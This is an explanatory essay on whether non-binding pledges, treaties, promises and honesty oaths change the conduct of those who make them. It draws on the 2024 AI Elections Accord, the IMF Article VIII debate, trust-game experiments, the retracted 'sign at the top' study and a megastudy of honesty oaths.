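# Whether non-binding signed commitments change the conduct of those who sign them

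## What a non-binding commitment is, and how to tell whether it changed anything

On 16 February 2024, at the Munich Security Conference, twenty technology companies, including Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, TikTok and X, signed *A Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections* (Munich Security Conference, 2024). They pledged to take eight steps, which included assessing their models for risk, "seeking to detect" deceptive election content on their platforms and telling the public how they dealt with it. The accord is "a voluntary framework of principles and actions" and sets no penalty for a company that takes none of these steps.

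A non-binding commitment is a stated promise that carries no legal penalty of its own if the signer breaks it, though another law may still punish the same conduct. The signer can be a person, company or state. Governments, trade associations, journals and investors often ask for such commitments, partly because they can get them quickly and without a legislature. Whether signers then behave differently is surprisingly hard to determine.

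The promises take a few main forms. A pledge, such as the Munich accord or the commitments AI companies made at the White House in 2023, is a list of things the signer says it will do, often announced at a public event. A code of conduct, such as the chemical industry's Responsible Care code, is a standing set of rules for how members of a trade or profession should work. A declaration is a statement of shared aims, usually made by governments. The AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026 ended with both a declaration and a set of voluntary commitments that AI companies endorsed (Fortune, 2026). Any of these forms can be a gated commitment, meaning a promise one must sign to get a benefit such as publication, membership or lighter supervision.

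A signature may do four different things. First, it may make the signer feel obliged to keep the promise, so that breaking it causes some discomfort even if nobody finds out.

A non-binding commitment may expose the signer to blame, but only if somebody later checks whether the signer kept it. In March 2026 seven technology companies signed the Ratepayer Protection Pledge. They agreed to "build, bring, or buy" new power generation for their data centres, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances Energy Affordability with the Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026). A speaker quoted in the White House's *President Trump Secures Historic Commitment to Keep Electricity Costs Down* (2026) said that by signing, the companies were "making themselves accountable" to the president and the American people.

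A signature may also show which companies were already willing to do what they promised. Those whose plans fit the commitment sign it and others stay away, so observers learn something about both groups even though neither has changed its plans. Signing may also give a company cover to carry on as before. At the same signing in March 2026, Trump said of the data centres that "they need some P.R. help", Inside Climate News reported. Taking on a commitment in form while leaving practice unchanged is called symbolic adoption. One document can have all four effects at once, for different signers.

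The Munich accord looks like a possible case of symbolic adoption, though the evidence is weaker than it first appears. A year later the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute in New York, reviewed what the signers, by then 27, had said about their own progress. Its report, *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025), found that 85 percent of them gave some information to a senator who wrote to ask, but fewer than half filed a report for the accord's own website, and only twelve answered the Center's request. Across the three occasions, the companies addressed on average about two thirds of the eight commitments. The accord contained no agreed measures of progress and no provision for outside verification, meaning a check by someone other than the signer on whether the promise was kept. The Center concluded that many companies could claim the goodwill of signing without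 accounting for what followed. But its figures measure reporting rather than conduct, because it took the companies' reports at face value. It also gave a company that reported nothing the same mark as one that made no progress, even if the first had done the work.

Better reporting would also not settle whether a commitment changed anything, because signers may promise what they are already doing. On the day the AI Elections Accord was signed, Bond (2024) noted in *Tech giants pledge action against deceptive AI in elections* that it largely described work already under way. Meta, TikTok and Google already required users to disclose realistic AI-generated posts, and OpenAI already barred the use of its tools for political campaigning. In the accord's *Progress Update*, where signers listed what they had done between February and September 2024, Adobe's entry opens with its role as co-founder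 of two bodies that work on marking the origin of content. One of those bodies had already produced a standard that the accord cites as an example, so Adobe may have kept its promise in full without the promise changing what it did.

### The comparison problem

The effect on signers is the difference between what signers did and what the same signers would have done without signing. Nobody can observe the second quantity. What people usually do instead is compare signers with non-signers, and that comparison mixes two things:

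gap between signers and non-signers = effect on signers + selection

Selection is a difference between signers and others that existed before signing and led some to sign. Suppose that companies which signed an environmental code cut their pollution by 12%, while companies which did not sign cut theirs by 4%. The gap is 8 points, and the sponsors of the code will be tempted to claim all 8. Now suppose the signers would have cut 9% anyway, because they had already ordered cleaner equipment. Then

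12 − 4 = (12 − 9) + (9 − 4)

and the effect is 3 points while selection is 5. The 9 appears once with a minus sign and once with a plus sign, so the equation holds whatever number one puts there. This is why the gap alone proves so little: a gap of 8 points is compatible with an effect of 8, of 3 or of zero.

Selection can also lead the plain comparison to understate a code's effect. If the worst polluters sign because they most need a better reputation, they might have cut only 2% without the code. The code's effect would then be 10 points and the selection effect minus 2, so the plain comparison would show a difference of only 8 points.

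To judge whether a commitment changed anything, researchers need a credible estimate of how signers would have behaved without it. The best way to get one is to choose at random who is offered the chance to sign, since the two groups then otherwise differ only by chance. Where that is impossible, researchers compare signers' conduct with a baseline, either their own conduct before signing or that of comparable non-signers. Both baselines can mislead. Signers' conduct may already have been changing for reasons that also led them to sign. Non-signers may imitate signers, which narrows the gap between them and makes the commitment's effect look smaller than it is. The Munich accord had no baseline of either kind.

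### A simple model of signing

A small model illustrates how the four functions of a signature interact. Its numbers are invented, so it does not estimate any real effect.

Let c be what keeping the promise costs a firm, minus what the firm gains from the conduct itself. A firm needs another reason to keep the promise only if c is positive, because with a negative c it would behave as promised anyway. Let g be the inner cost of breaking the promise, p the chance that someone sees a breach, L the firm's loss if they do, and B the benefit of signing.

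Breaking the promise costs a firm g + pL on average, so a firm that has signed breaks it if c exceeds that amount. The firm anticipates this choice before signing, so it signs if B is at least the smaller of c and g + pL.

In a hypothetical example, four firms have c = −1, 2, 8 and 15, with B = 10, g = 1 and L = 20. Breaking the promise costs 1 + 0.1 × 20 = 3 if p = 0.1, and 1 + 0.5 × 20 = 11 if p = 0.5.

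| Cost of keeping the promise (c) | Breaches hard to see (p = 0.1) | Breaches easier to see (p = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | signs and keeps it, no change in conduct | signs and keeps it, no change in conduct |
| 2 | signs and keeps it, conduct changes | signs and keeps it, conduct changes |
| 8 | signs and breaks it | signs and keeps it, conduct changes |
| 15 | signs and breaks it | does not sign |

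When breaches are hard to see, all four firms sign, so the organiser can announce that the whole industry has joined, but only two keep the promise and only one has changed its conduct. When breaches are easier to see, the fourth firm stays out and the other three sign and keep the promise. Two of those three have changed their conduct, so the pledge has changed twice as many firms even though fewer signed.

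The selection formula also applies to the second case, where all three signers behave well and the one non-signer does not, a gap of 100 percentage points. One of the signers would have behaved well without signing, so the effect on signers is about 67 points and selection accounts for about 33.

A larger benefit from signing improves conduct only until it equals the cost of breaking the promise. If p stays at 0.1, that cost is 3. With a benefit of 2, only the firms with c = −1 and c = 2 sign, and both keep their word. With a benefit of 3, the other two firms also sign, intending to break the promise. Raising the benefit further, to 10 or even 100, improves nobody's conduct. In general, the firms that change are those whose cost c is above zero and no greater than the smaller of B and g + pL. Once the benefit reaches g + pL, every firm signs, so a signature no longer helps to tell firms apart.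 This matters for gated commitments, where the benefit may be large and the checking slight.

The wording of a promise also matters, because loose wording lowers c. The Munich text is full of phrases such as "working toward" and "continuing to invest". O'Brien and Swenson, in *Tech giants sign voluntary accord to combat election deepfakes generated with AI* (2024), judged that vague terms and the lack of binding requirements had probably helped to win over such a varied group of companies. If a promise is loose enough, c is at or below zero for nearly everyone, so nearly everyone signs it and keeps it, and recorded compliance is high.

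The model treats the costs as fixed, but a company that signs may hire people to carry out the promise, and they may then argue for doing more. It also assumes that firms know their costs in advance, so it leaves out firms that sign in good faith and later find the promise too expensive.

### Do agreements constrain states or screen them?

Scholars of international relations have debated the same problem using real data. States mostly comply with the treaties they sign. This may be because treaties constrain them, or because treaties screen them, so that the states that join are those that would have complied anyway. The sharpest debate is about Article VIII of the treaty that governs the International Monetary Fund (IMF).

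A state that accepts Article VIII promises, among other things, not to restrict payments on its current account. For example, it must let importers get the foreign currency they need to pay foreign suppliers. States can join the Fund without accepting the article, and many waited decades to accept it, but they cannot withdraw the commitment afterwards. Unlike the Munich accord, Article VIII is legally binding. The Fund can cut off a violator's access to its resources, though it has very rarely done so. The Dominican Republic restricted payments in each of the 31 years from 1967 to 1997, although it was committed throughout. Article VIII is a useful comparison because it is a formal promise with little enforcement, and there are yearly public records of who kept it.

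In those records, signers restricted payments in about 26% of country-years and non-signers in about 76%. Researchers disagree about how much of this raw gap of 50 percentage points was caused by signing.

In *International Law and State Behavior*, Simmons (2000) analyzed observations on 133 countries with a logit model, a standard method for estimating the probability of a yes-or-no outcome. She controlled for economic growth, the balance of payments, reserves, swings in export and import prices, use of IMF credit and the time since a country last imposed restrictions. She estimated that an otherwise identical country had a 0.87 probability of restricting payments without the commitment and 0.69 with it, a difference of 18 percentage points. The difference peaked at about 27 points two years after a country had lifted its restrictions and had almost disappeared after six. Simmons attributed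 this to reputation. She argued that a government that has made a formal promise loses more credibility with investors and traders if it reimposes restrictions, and that it most needs to reassure them just after a lapse.

Controls of this kind account only for measured differences. Simmons acknowledged in a footnote that countries did not accept Article VIII at random and that she did not model this in her estimate. Von Stein (2005) based her objection on this point in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*. She compared the situation to a drug trial in which patients choose whether to take the drug, so the two groups differ in health before treatment begins. The IMF also selected among countries, first pressing them to lift their restrictions and usually urging them to sign only once they had largely done so.

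Using the same data, von Stein found that conduct changed about four years before signing, when the share of future signers with restrictions fell from 70% to 31%. In those four years, future signers were statistically indistinguishable from countries that had already signed. She then modelled whether a state signs, whether a signer restricts payments and whether a non-signer does, with a separate equation for each. The model allows unmeasured influences on signing, such as a government's commitment to liberal economic policy, to be correlated with unmeasured influences on restrictions. The correlation was strong among signers (−0.53), so the unmeasured influences that made states more likely to sign also made them less likely to restrict payments. After accounting for this, she estimated that signing reduced the probability of restrictions by 13 percentage points in the first year after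 a country had liberalised and by almost nothing from the second year on. She attributed between 31% and 95% of the standard estimate of signing's effect to selection.

She concluded that Article VIII works mainly as a screen. Qualifying takes real political effort, which deters governments that do not mean to comply, so markets can infer from a signature that a government intends to comply, even if signing does not restrain it.

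In their reply, *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, Simmons and Hopkins (2005) accepted that selection was a real problem but rejected most of the rest of von Stein's critique. They argued that a treaty can both screen and constrain, since even a sincere government will sometimes be tempted to renege. They also found a technical fault in von Stein's model, which included a variable that could equal one only for countries that had already signed. With such a variable, the estimates do not converge on the correct values however much data one has. When they re-ran her model without the selection correction, the first-year effect rose only from about 10 points to about 14. By their account, most of the difference between the two studies came from other choices, especially how each had allowed for the time since the last restriction.

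They then took 66 cases in which a country signed and searched 1,634 six-year stretches without a signature for close matches. Each match had to have the same record of restrictions as the signer had in the four years before signing. To capture political will, they also took account of whether a country had opened itself to foreign capital and joined the world trade system. They found good matches for 42 to 47 of the signers. In the year after signing, signers were 24.2 percentage points less likely to restrict payments than their matches, with a 95% confidence interval from 3.9 to 43.1.

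This comparison is much better than the raw gap, but the interval is very wide, and about a third of the signers were left out because they had no match. Matching also cannot rule out the explanation that von Stein found most plausible. Two governments may have identical records for four years before one decides to liberalise for good, and that decision leads it both to lift its restrictions and to sign.

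Part of the disagreement is about what counts as an effect. If a government lifts restrictions in order to qualify for Article VIII, the prospect of signing has changed its conduct, and Simmons and Hopkins would credit the treaty with that change. This is fair in principle. Von Stein had already answered that restrictions crept back after the year of signing, which is odd for a government worried about its reputation, and that future signers had restricted payments less than other states even long before they signed. Her evidence makes selection hard to deny, but it does not reduce the effect to zero, and her own figure for the first year is a substantial 13 points.

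The IMF also looked at conduct before it encouraged a signature, an advantage that most sponsors of voluntary promises lack. In the model above, the firms with costs of 8 and 15 could sign and carry on as before because nobody checked their conduct first. Without such a check, a signature is weaker evidence even of good intentions. Random assignment would settle the size of the effect, but nobody can assign treaty obligations to states at random. Experimenters can do something close to it with promises between strangers in a laboratory.

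## Promises in laboratory games

Economists study unenforceable promises by paying strangers to play short games in which one player earns more by breaking a promise. Much of this work builds on a game in *Promises and Partnership* (Charness and Dufwenberg, 2006), which was played by students at the University of California, Santa Barbara.

### A game in which breaking a promise pays

Two anonymous players, A and B, are paired once. A first chooses Out or In. If A chooses Out, each gets $5 and the game ends. If A chooses In, the payoffs depend on whether B chooses Roll or Don't Roll. Don't Roll gives B $14 and A nothing. Roll gives B $10, and A gets nothing if a die lands on 1 and $12 otherwise. Rolling therefore costs B $4 and gives A $10 on average.

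If both players care only about money, B never rolls. A foresees this and chooses Out, so they get $5 each, although both could have expected $10. An A who gets nothing cannot tell whether B chose not to roll or rolled a 1, which economists call hidden action. The researchers rolled a die for every B, including those who had chosen Don't Roll, so that nobody else in the room could tell either. In the earlier model of signing, this means that p, the chance that someone sees a breach, is close to zero, so B keeps a promise only if g, the inner cost of breaking it, is greater than $4.

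In some sessions, B could first write A a message on a sheet of paper. Without messages, 44% of Bs chose Roll (20 of 45). With messages, 67% did (28 of 42). Messages also made A more trusting, raising the share who chose In from 56% to 74%. The share of pairs in which A chose In and B chose Roll rose from 20% to 50%. When A wrote to B instead, 39% of Bs chose Roll, slightly fewer than without messages. When the researchers raised the payoff for Out to $7 each, cooperation fell, but messages from B still raised the Roll rate from 25% to 49%.

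About half of the Bs who could write made a promise or stated an intention to roll. Of these, 79% rolled, compared with 33% of the others. One B wrote "Choose In and I will Roll You have my word" but did not roll. Another wrote mostly about having to do laundry that night, promised nothing, and rolled.

The gap between 79% and 33% partly reflects selection, because Bs decided for themselves whether to promise. The comparison between sessions is safer, since the researchers decided who could write. Across the two versions of the game combined, the overall Roll rate was 34% without messages and 57% with them. It would not have risen if promising had only sorted the trustworthy from the rest. The chance to write therefore changed what some people did, but this does not show that promises were the reason, since Bs may have treated A better simply because they had some contact.

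### Guilt or one's own word

Charness and Dufwenberg explain the result by guilt aversion, meaning that people dislike giving others less than they think those others expect. Let τ be B's estimate of how likely A thinks it is that B will roll, and let γ be B's sensitivity to guilt. B then believes that A expects $10τ from choosing In. By not rolling, B leaves A with nothing and suffers guilt worth $10γτ. So B rolls if

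14 − 10γτ < 10, which is the same as γτ > 0.4.

A promise works by raising τ. In the version of the game where Out paid $5, Bs' average estimate of As' expectations was about 46% without messages and 64% with them. For a B with γ = 0.7 (an invented value), guilt at 46% is equivalent to losing 0.7 × $4.60 = $3.22. That is less than the $4 B gains by not rolling, so B doesn't roll. At 64% it is equivalent to losing 0.7 × $6.40 = $4.48, so B rolls. On this account, promises matter only because people believe them. Charness and Dufwenberg contrast this with poker, where players can bluff without guilt because nobody expects them to tell the truth.

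To test the theory, the researchers paid Bs to guess what As had predicted. In all five versions of the experiment, Bs who rolled thought that As expected more of them. In the $5 version with messages from B, for instance, the average guess was 73% among those who rolled and 45% among those who did not. But the researchers asked for these guesses after B had chosen, and conceded that the choice might have shaped the guess. Someone who has decided to roll may assume that others expected it.

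Vanberg (2008), in *Why Do People Keep Their Promises?*, separated a dislike of disappointing people from a dislike of breaking one's word. In his experiment, 192 students in Jena, Germany, played eight rounds, each with a new partner. Two students exchanged short typed messages, and a lottery then made one of them the decider, who faced the same choice as B above, but in euros. Before the deciders chose, the computer switched half of them to a partner from another conversation. Deciders knew whether they had been switched and could read what their new partner had been told. The partners never learned whether they had been switched.

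A partner who had received a promise therefore had the same reason to expect a roll with or without a switch, and the deciders knew this. Deciders who had promised to roll did so 73% of the time when they stayed with their partner, but only 54% of the time when they got a new partner who had received a promise from someone else. Their estimates of what the partner expected were almost the same in both cases, at 0.80 and 0.76 on a scale from 0 to 1. If people kept promises only to avoid disappointing others, they should have rolled about as often in both cases.

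The deciders with new partners provide a second test, because some of those partners had received a promise from somebody else and some had not. Among deciders who had made a promise, those whose new partner had received one thought the partner expected more (0.76 against 0.62), but the two groups rolled about equally often (54% against 52%). Vanberg concluded that people want to keep their word for its own sake. Guilt aversion may still play some part, because deciders who thought their partner expected more were more likely to roll even after he controlled for promises. But their choices could again have shaped their beliefs.

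Vanberg also repeated the simpler comparison between playing with and without messages and found that messages raised the Roll rate from 51% to 74%, a rise very close to the one in California.

### Do promises make people trustworthy?

Both studies let players decide whether to promise, so neither rules out that trustworthy people are simply more likely to promise. Ismayilov and Potters (2015) tested this in *Why do promises affect trustworthiness, or do they?*, using a trust game in which some messages never reached A. Even when their message wasn't delivered, Bs who had written a promise were more likely to keep it than Bs who hadn't were to cooperate. In an earlier version, *Promises as commitments*, they took this to mean that a promise commits the person who makes it, whether or not anyone receives it.

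They then added a control group in which Bs could write to A but could not promise anything, and average cooperation did not fall. So they reversed their conclusion and argued that promises do not make people trustworthy, and that cooperators are just more likely to make them.

Banning promises is a good way to test whether promises themselves change behavior, because it doesn't change who is playing. Cooperative players may be more likely to promise. That would also explain why Bs who wrote without promising did so badly in California, since that group would have been left with the less cooperative players. But a B who cannot promise may write something friendly that creates nearly the same obligation. An experiment of this kind can also easily miss a moderate effect.

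Vanberg's results also suggest that promisers were not simply nicer people. Among deciders who kept the partner they had written to, 73% of promisers rolled, compared with 52% of the others. Nicer people should have treated new partners better too, but both groups rolled 54% of the time when they had a new partner (158 of 294 promisers and 49 of 90 others). Because the computer chose at random who got a new partner, selection cannot explain why promisers treated their own partners better than new ones.

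Rapport could explain the difference, since promisers may have had warmer conversations and kept their word because they liked the other person. But deciders who had not promised had also exchanged messages, and they treated their own partner no better than a new one. A promise to a particular person probably has some effect of its own. The effect may be as large as 20 percentage points in Vanberg's game, but the result of Ismayilov and Potters makes it hard to be confident of any figure.

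### Prewritten and requested promises

People who sign a pledge or an honesty oath usually sign words someone else wrote, often because they were asked to. In the experiments described so far, players wrote their own messages. Charness and Dufwenberg (2010), in *Bare promises*, returned to their trust game but let B send only the fixed sentence "I promise to choose Roll" or a blank sheet. *Broken Promises* (Charness and Dufwenberg, 2008), an earlier working paper with the same design, described such bare promises as "much less effective" than free messages.

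*Elicited vs. voluntary promises* (Ismayilov and Potters, 2017) reports an Amsterdam experiment on requests. Of the 84 A players who could write to B before B replied, 61 asked B to promise or to roll. In a comparison group of about 30 pairs, only B could write. The paper also lists the rates from the two California studies, so the results can be compared.

| What happened before B chose | Bs who promised | Promisers who rolled | All Bs who rolled | As who chose In |
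|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charness and Dufwenberg: no message | – | – | 44% | 56% |
| Charness and Dufwenberg: B wrote freely | 57% | 75% | 67% | 74% |
| Charness and Dufwenberg: fixed sentence or blank sheet | 85% | 61% | 58% | 52% |
| Ismayilov and Potters: B wrote freely | 70% | 57% | 50% | 60% |
| Ismayilov and Potters: B wrote freely after A asked | 95% | 50% | 49% | 84% |

In both pairs of experiments, the change that produced more promises also lowered the share of promisers who rolled. With the fixed sentence, 85% of Bs promised, but As were no more willing to choose In than when B could not send a message. As seem to have understood that a sentence anyone can send by handing over a sheet of paper is weak evidence of what the sender will do.

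It is much less clear whether the fixed sentence changed what Bs did. Their Roll rate of 58% is 14 points above the rate without messages, but with fewer than 50 Bs in each group, the 95% confidence interval for that difference runs from roughly −6 to 34 points. The rate is only 9 points below the rate with free messages, a difference that could easily be chance. So there is good evidence that people trust a prewritten promise less than a freely written one, but only weak evidence that promisers are less likely to keep it.

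Asking for a promise raised the share of Bs who promised from 70% to 95%, but the share who rolled stayed at about half. The As still relied more on promises they had asked for, with 86% choosing In after one, compared with 67% after a promise in the group where only B could write. Part of this difference is selection, because the As who ask are probably those who are ready to trust a B who promises.

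A request also makes it harder to learn from a missing promise. Of the Bs who were not asked, nine made no promise, and only one of those nine rolled. Of the 61 Bs whom A asked, only three made no promise. These numbers are tiny, but they fit the earlier model, in which observers learn nothing from a signature once every firm signs.

Ismayilov and Potters found no sign that people feel freer to break a promise they made on request than one they volunteered. Bs kept about half of each kind. But with 58 promises of one kind and 35 of the other, the true difference could be around 20 percentage points in either direction.

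Belot, Bhaskar and van de Ven, in *Promises and cooperation* (2010), had reached a different view by studying a Dutch television game show. At the end of the show, two contestants gave short speeches and then played a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Some contestants promised to cooperate without prompting, and the host sometimes asked the others for a promise. According to Ismayilov and Potters, only the voluntary promises were associated with more cooperation, and Belot and her colleagues suggested that breaking a promise feels less wrong to someone who felt forced to make it.

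The show has the advantage of being public and outside the laboratory. But the host asked only contestants who had not already promised, and some of them had presumably kept quiet because they planned to defect. They might have broken a promise even if nobody had asked for it. The Amsterdam experiment matched players without regard to how trustworthy they were, so the Bs who received a request should have been much like those who did not. That makes it better evidence about the effect of asking, despite its small size.

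Requests from a third party may work less well. In Amsterdam, the request came from player A, who would lose if B broke the promise, while the television host had nothing at stake. Governments and trade associations that collect signatures are often more like the host than player A.

### What the games leave open about organisations

Breaking a promise in these games earned a student about $4, and the whole session took around an hour. A company may save millions by breaking a pledge that it would otherwise have to keep for years. The two explanations of promise keeping differ on how much the size of the stakes matters. In the guilt model, multiplying every payoff by a million does not change the prediction, because the temptation and the other player's disappointment grow together and the condition is still γτ > 0.4. But if breaking one's word causes a fixed amount of discomfort, a large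 enough temptation will outweigh it. Vanberg's experiment favours the view that people dislike breaking their word in itself, but it used only one level of stakes and does not show whether the discomfort is fixed.

Organisations also divide a promise between people, which the students could not do. A chief executive signs, and others, some of whom join years later, decide whether to do what the document says. The closest laboratory case is in Vanberg's experiment, where some deciders met a partner who had received a promise from someone else. Those deciders behaved as if there had been no promise. The comparison is loose, since employees act in the company's name and Vanberg's deciders owed nothing to the person who had promised. Still, the result gives some reason to doubt that a signer's sense of obligation passes to colleagues without further effort. Public pledges also have no single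 recipient, whereas the students kept their word mainly to the person they had given it to.

Companies, however, have other reasons to keep promises. They can write a pledge into budgets and job descriptions, so that employees carry it out whatever they think of it. They also deal with the same customers and regulators repeatedly, and may lose business if they break their word. The games deliberately exclude both, so a company might still keep a promise that these students would have broken, even if nobody there felt obliged to keep it.

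## Honesty oaths and signatures on forms

Tax offices, insurers and employers collect many prewritten promises. People who fill in a tax return or an insurance form usually sign a statement that the information is true. Lying on the form is often illegal even without a signature, so these organizations ask for one partly in the hope that people who have given their word will lie less. Researchers can test the effect of signing a form more easily than the effect of signing a treaty, because they can decide at random who signs the form.

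### Moving the signature to the top

In 2012 Lisa Shu and four co-authors reported that people cheat less if they sign at the top of a form instead of the bottom. The researchers thought that signing first would bring honesty to mind before people decided what to write.

In two laboratory experiments, with 101 and 60 students, participants solved puzzles, reported their scores and travel costs on a mock tax form, and received money for what they claimed. Those who signed at the top of the form claimed fewer solved puzzles, with an effect size of 1.05 in one experiment and 0.53 in the other. The effect size, d, is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individual results vary. An effect of 1.05 would be remarkably large for a change in where people sign.

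The paper also included a field experiment with 13,488 customers of a car insurer in the southeastern United States, who reported their odometer readings. Customers who signed at the top reported driving about 2,400 more miles, or 10% more, than those who signed at the bottom. The authors took this as a sign of honesty, since customers have a reason to understate how much they drive.

Governments around the world tried having people sign at the top of forms because it looked inexpensive, but one local government spent six months and $15,000 in staff time trying to make the change. *Signing at the beginning versus at the end does not decrease dishonesty* (Kristal, Whillans and colleagues, 2020) reports that example and six new studies with 5,794 people. Its seven authors include all five who wrote the original 2012 paper. Five of the studies used dice or scrambled words, some online and some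 in a laboratory. The sixth repeated the first of the 2012 laboratory experiments with 1,235 people, about twelve times as many as before, and had an 80% chance of detecting an effect size as small as 0.1. Signing at the top did not reduce cheating in any of the six studies. Kristal and colleagues advised officials to stop using the method.

Kristal and colleagues also noticed that in the insurance data, the two groups' average odometer readings already differed by about 15,000 miles before the experiment began, more than six times the effect that the paper had reported. A gap that large would be almost impossible if the insurer had assigned more than 13,000 customers at random. They suspected that the random assignment had failed, and they put the data online.

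A group of anonymous researchers downloaded the file and found a much bigger problem, which they described in 2021 with the team that runs Data Colada, a blog about research methods. Customers were as likely to have driven 45,000 miles between the two odometer readings as 5,000, and nobody had driven more than 50,000, whereas real mileages cluster around a middle value. People also tend to round large numbers when they write them down. Many of the earlier readings ended in 00 or 000, but the later ones did so no more often than chance would produce. Half of the earlier readings for customers' first cars were in a different typeface from the rest. Records in one typeface tended to have a close match in the other, with each mileage higher by less than 1,000.

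Data Colada concluded that somebody had copied existing records with small random changes, then produced all the later readings with a random number generator. It could not tell from the data who had done it. The journal retracted the 2012 paper in 2021.

The replications mainly compared people who signed at the top of a form with people who signed at the bottom, so they do not show that signatures do nothing. If signing had made both groups more honest by the same amount, the comparison would still have found no difference, as Kristal and colleagues warned. Their dice study did include some people who signed nothing, and their reports were much the same as those of people who signed at the bottom. But the study had only 444 participants in six conditions, and Kristal and colleagues thought this was too little evidence to say whether signing is better than not signing.

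### Twenty-one oaths in a tax game

*Effectiveness of ex ante honesty oaths in reducing dishonesty depends on content* (Zickfeld, Ścigała and colleagues, 2025; online 2024) is the largest test of making a promise against not making one. It is a megastudy, an experiment that tries many interventions on the same population with the same outcome measure, and it tested 21 oaths on 21,506 people in the United Kingdom and the United States. Two of its 42 authors also co-wrote the retracted paper, but Zickfeld managed and analysed the data.

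Participants earned money by sorting numbers into odd and even. They then reported their earnings and paid 35% of the reported amount in tax, which went to the Red Cross. For example, someone who earned £2 would keep £1.30 if they reported all of it and the full £2 if they reported nothing. The researchers knew what each person had earned, so they could calculate tax compliance, the share of actual income that was reported.

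Ten of the 21 oaths clearly raised compliance, by 4.5 to 8.5 percentage points. The preprint of the same study, *I Solemnly Swear I’m Up To Good* (Zickfeld, Ścigała and colleagues, 2024), gives the wording and results of all of them. These are some of the best and worst:

| What participants swore | Average compliance | Share of tax lost |
|---|---|---|
| No oath | 82.3% | 21.9% |
| To be honest, "to earn the trust of my fellow citizens" | 82.7% | 21.2% |
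| To be honest, "upon my honor" | 84.5% | 18.5% |
| To "provide honest information in this study" | 85.0% | 18.1% |
| To be honest, knowing that false reports take money from the Red Cross | 88.5% | 13.0% |
| To be honest, knowing that "misreporting is forbidden in this study" | 89.4% | 12.0% |
| To be honest "when reporting my final income from the sorting task" | 89.7% | 11.6% |

The most effective oath differs from the plain one only in naming the act it covers. People who promise to be honest "in this study" can tell themselves they meant the questionnaire, but they can hardly do so after promising to be honest about their income from the sorting task. Swearing on one's honour did no better than the plain oath, and appeals to trust and empathy did slightly worse.

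These results may reflect information as well as commitment. Some players may have assumed that under-reporting was allowed until they read that the study forbade it. The megastudy had no group that read this rule without being asked to promise anything, so it cannot separate the effect of the promise from the effect of reading the rule.

The figure of 8.5 points also needs some care. It is a little higher than the 7.4-point difference between the plain averages in the table, and the best performer of 21 oaths probably also benefited from some luck. Zickfeld and colleagues corrected for this by pulling extreme estimates towards the average, which left the best oath with an effect size of 0.17. For all oaths together the effect size was 0.09, with an average gain of 3.9 points according to IESE Insight's *Honesty oaths can help companies curb dishonest behavior*, a summary from one author's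 business school. Before the analysis, the researchers had set 0.15, or roughly five points, as the smallest effect worth caring about. A typical oath falls short of that, but the best ones probably do a little better and cost almost nothing.

Experts were poor at predicting which oaths would work best. The collaborators proposed 98 interventions and chose the 20 they expected to be most effective and feasible, then added the plain declaration. At least ten of the chosen 20 made no clear difference. One of the 20 was an oath written by ChatGPT, which came joint sixth. When asked to forecast the results, behavioural scientists and finance experts were more accurate than members of the public, but neither the experts nor the public identified the most effective oaths. An organisation that drafts an oath without testing it is therefore likely to choose one of the weaker ones.

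How people took the oath mattered less than its wording. Retyping the oath instead of ticking a box added almost nothing on average (an effect size of 0.02). IESE Insight still recommends retyping because it seemed to strengthen two of the oaths, including the best one. But with 21 oaths to compare, a couple of such differences could easily be chance, and the overall test showed no sign that retyping helped some oaths more than others. Taking the oath just before reporting income worked only slightly better than taking it before the sorting task (an effect size of 0.07). This comparison is the closest the megastudy comes to the idea behind the 2012 paper.

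### Lies that nobody can catch

Researchers could see who lied in the tax game, but *Commitment to honesty oaths decreases dishonesty* (Zickfeld, Ścigała and colleagues, 2023) had already tested oaths in games where individual liars could not be identified. In five of its seven studies, participants privately chose one of six shapes, saw a payment randomly attached to each shape, and then reported which one they had chosen. Other participants rolled dice at home. Honest reports would average 3.5 on a scale from 1 to 6, so a higher average meant that some people were lying.

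Across 7,566 people in the United Kingdom, the United States and Mexico, typing out an oath reduced dishonesty with an effect size of 0.13, or roughly a fifth of a point on the scale. In one of the studies, a dice game in the United States, the average report was 4.69 with the oath and 4.64 without it. The paper describes this as an increase in dishonesty, but the difference is well within chance and is little evidence that oaths backfire.

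Half of the participants had a partner, and in most of the studies partners shared their winnings. The oath worked about half as well for these participants, with an effect size of 0.07. Employees who misreport something at work often do it for a team or a manager, so this result matters more for organisations than the effect on people playing alone.

Older research suggested larger effects. A meta-analysis of 124 results, cited by Zickfeld and colleagues, found an average effect size of 0.27. But studies that find no effect are less likely to be published, and correcting for this lowered the estimate to as little as 0.14, which is close to what the larger and more recent experiments found.

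An honesty oath can have a small effect on average but a larger one on the worst behaviour. *Do truth-telling oaths improve honesty in crowd-working?* (Jacquemet, James and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment in which 1,366 people on Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs were asked to flip a coin ten times, with ten cents for every head they reported. Half were first asked to swear on their honour to answer truthfully, and only two refused. The oath lowered the average claim only from 6.33 heads to 6.06, but the share of workers who claimed ten heads fell from 17.8% to 12.9%. The chance of flipping ten heads is about one in a thousand, so nearly all of these claims were lies.

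The oath had no clear effect on whether workers flipped the coin. About 43% of workers without the oath answered in under 30 seconds, too fast to find a coin, flip it ten times and enter the result. Among workers who took the oath, 40% did, a difference that chance could explain. They had sworn only to answer truthfully, so perhaps many felt that skipping the flips did not break their word.

Students at a French business school also read their oath fairly narrowly. In *Can We Commit Future Managers to Honesty?* (Jacquemet, Luchini and colleagues, 2021), 130 of them saw the roll of a die and reported it to another student, who then had to guess the number. In one version, a lie that the other student believed gained the sender about €0.30 and cost the other student €1.50. In another, it gained each of them €3. Without an oath, 33% told the selfish lie and 79% told the lie that helped both.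 With an oath, selfish lies fell by 70%, to about one student in ten. Lies that helped both fell by only 14%, which was not statistically significant.

The result may mean that people who have sworn to be honest still feel free to tell a lie that harms nobody. The larger temptation may explain it just as well, since the sender gained ten times as much from that lie as from the selfish one. Either explanation is a problem for professional oaths, because misreporting in a company often benefits everyone in the conversation at the expense of someone outside it, and the sums are much larger.

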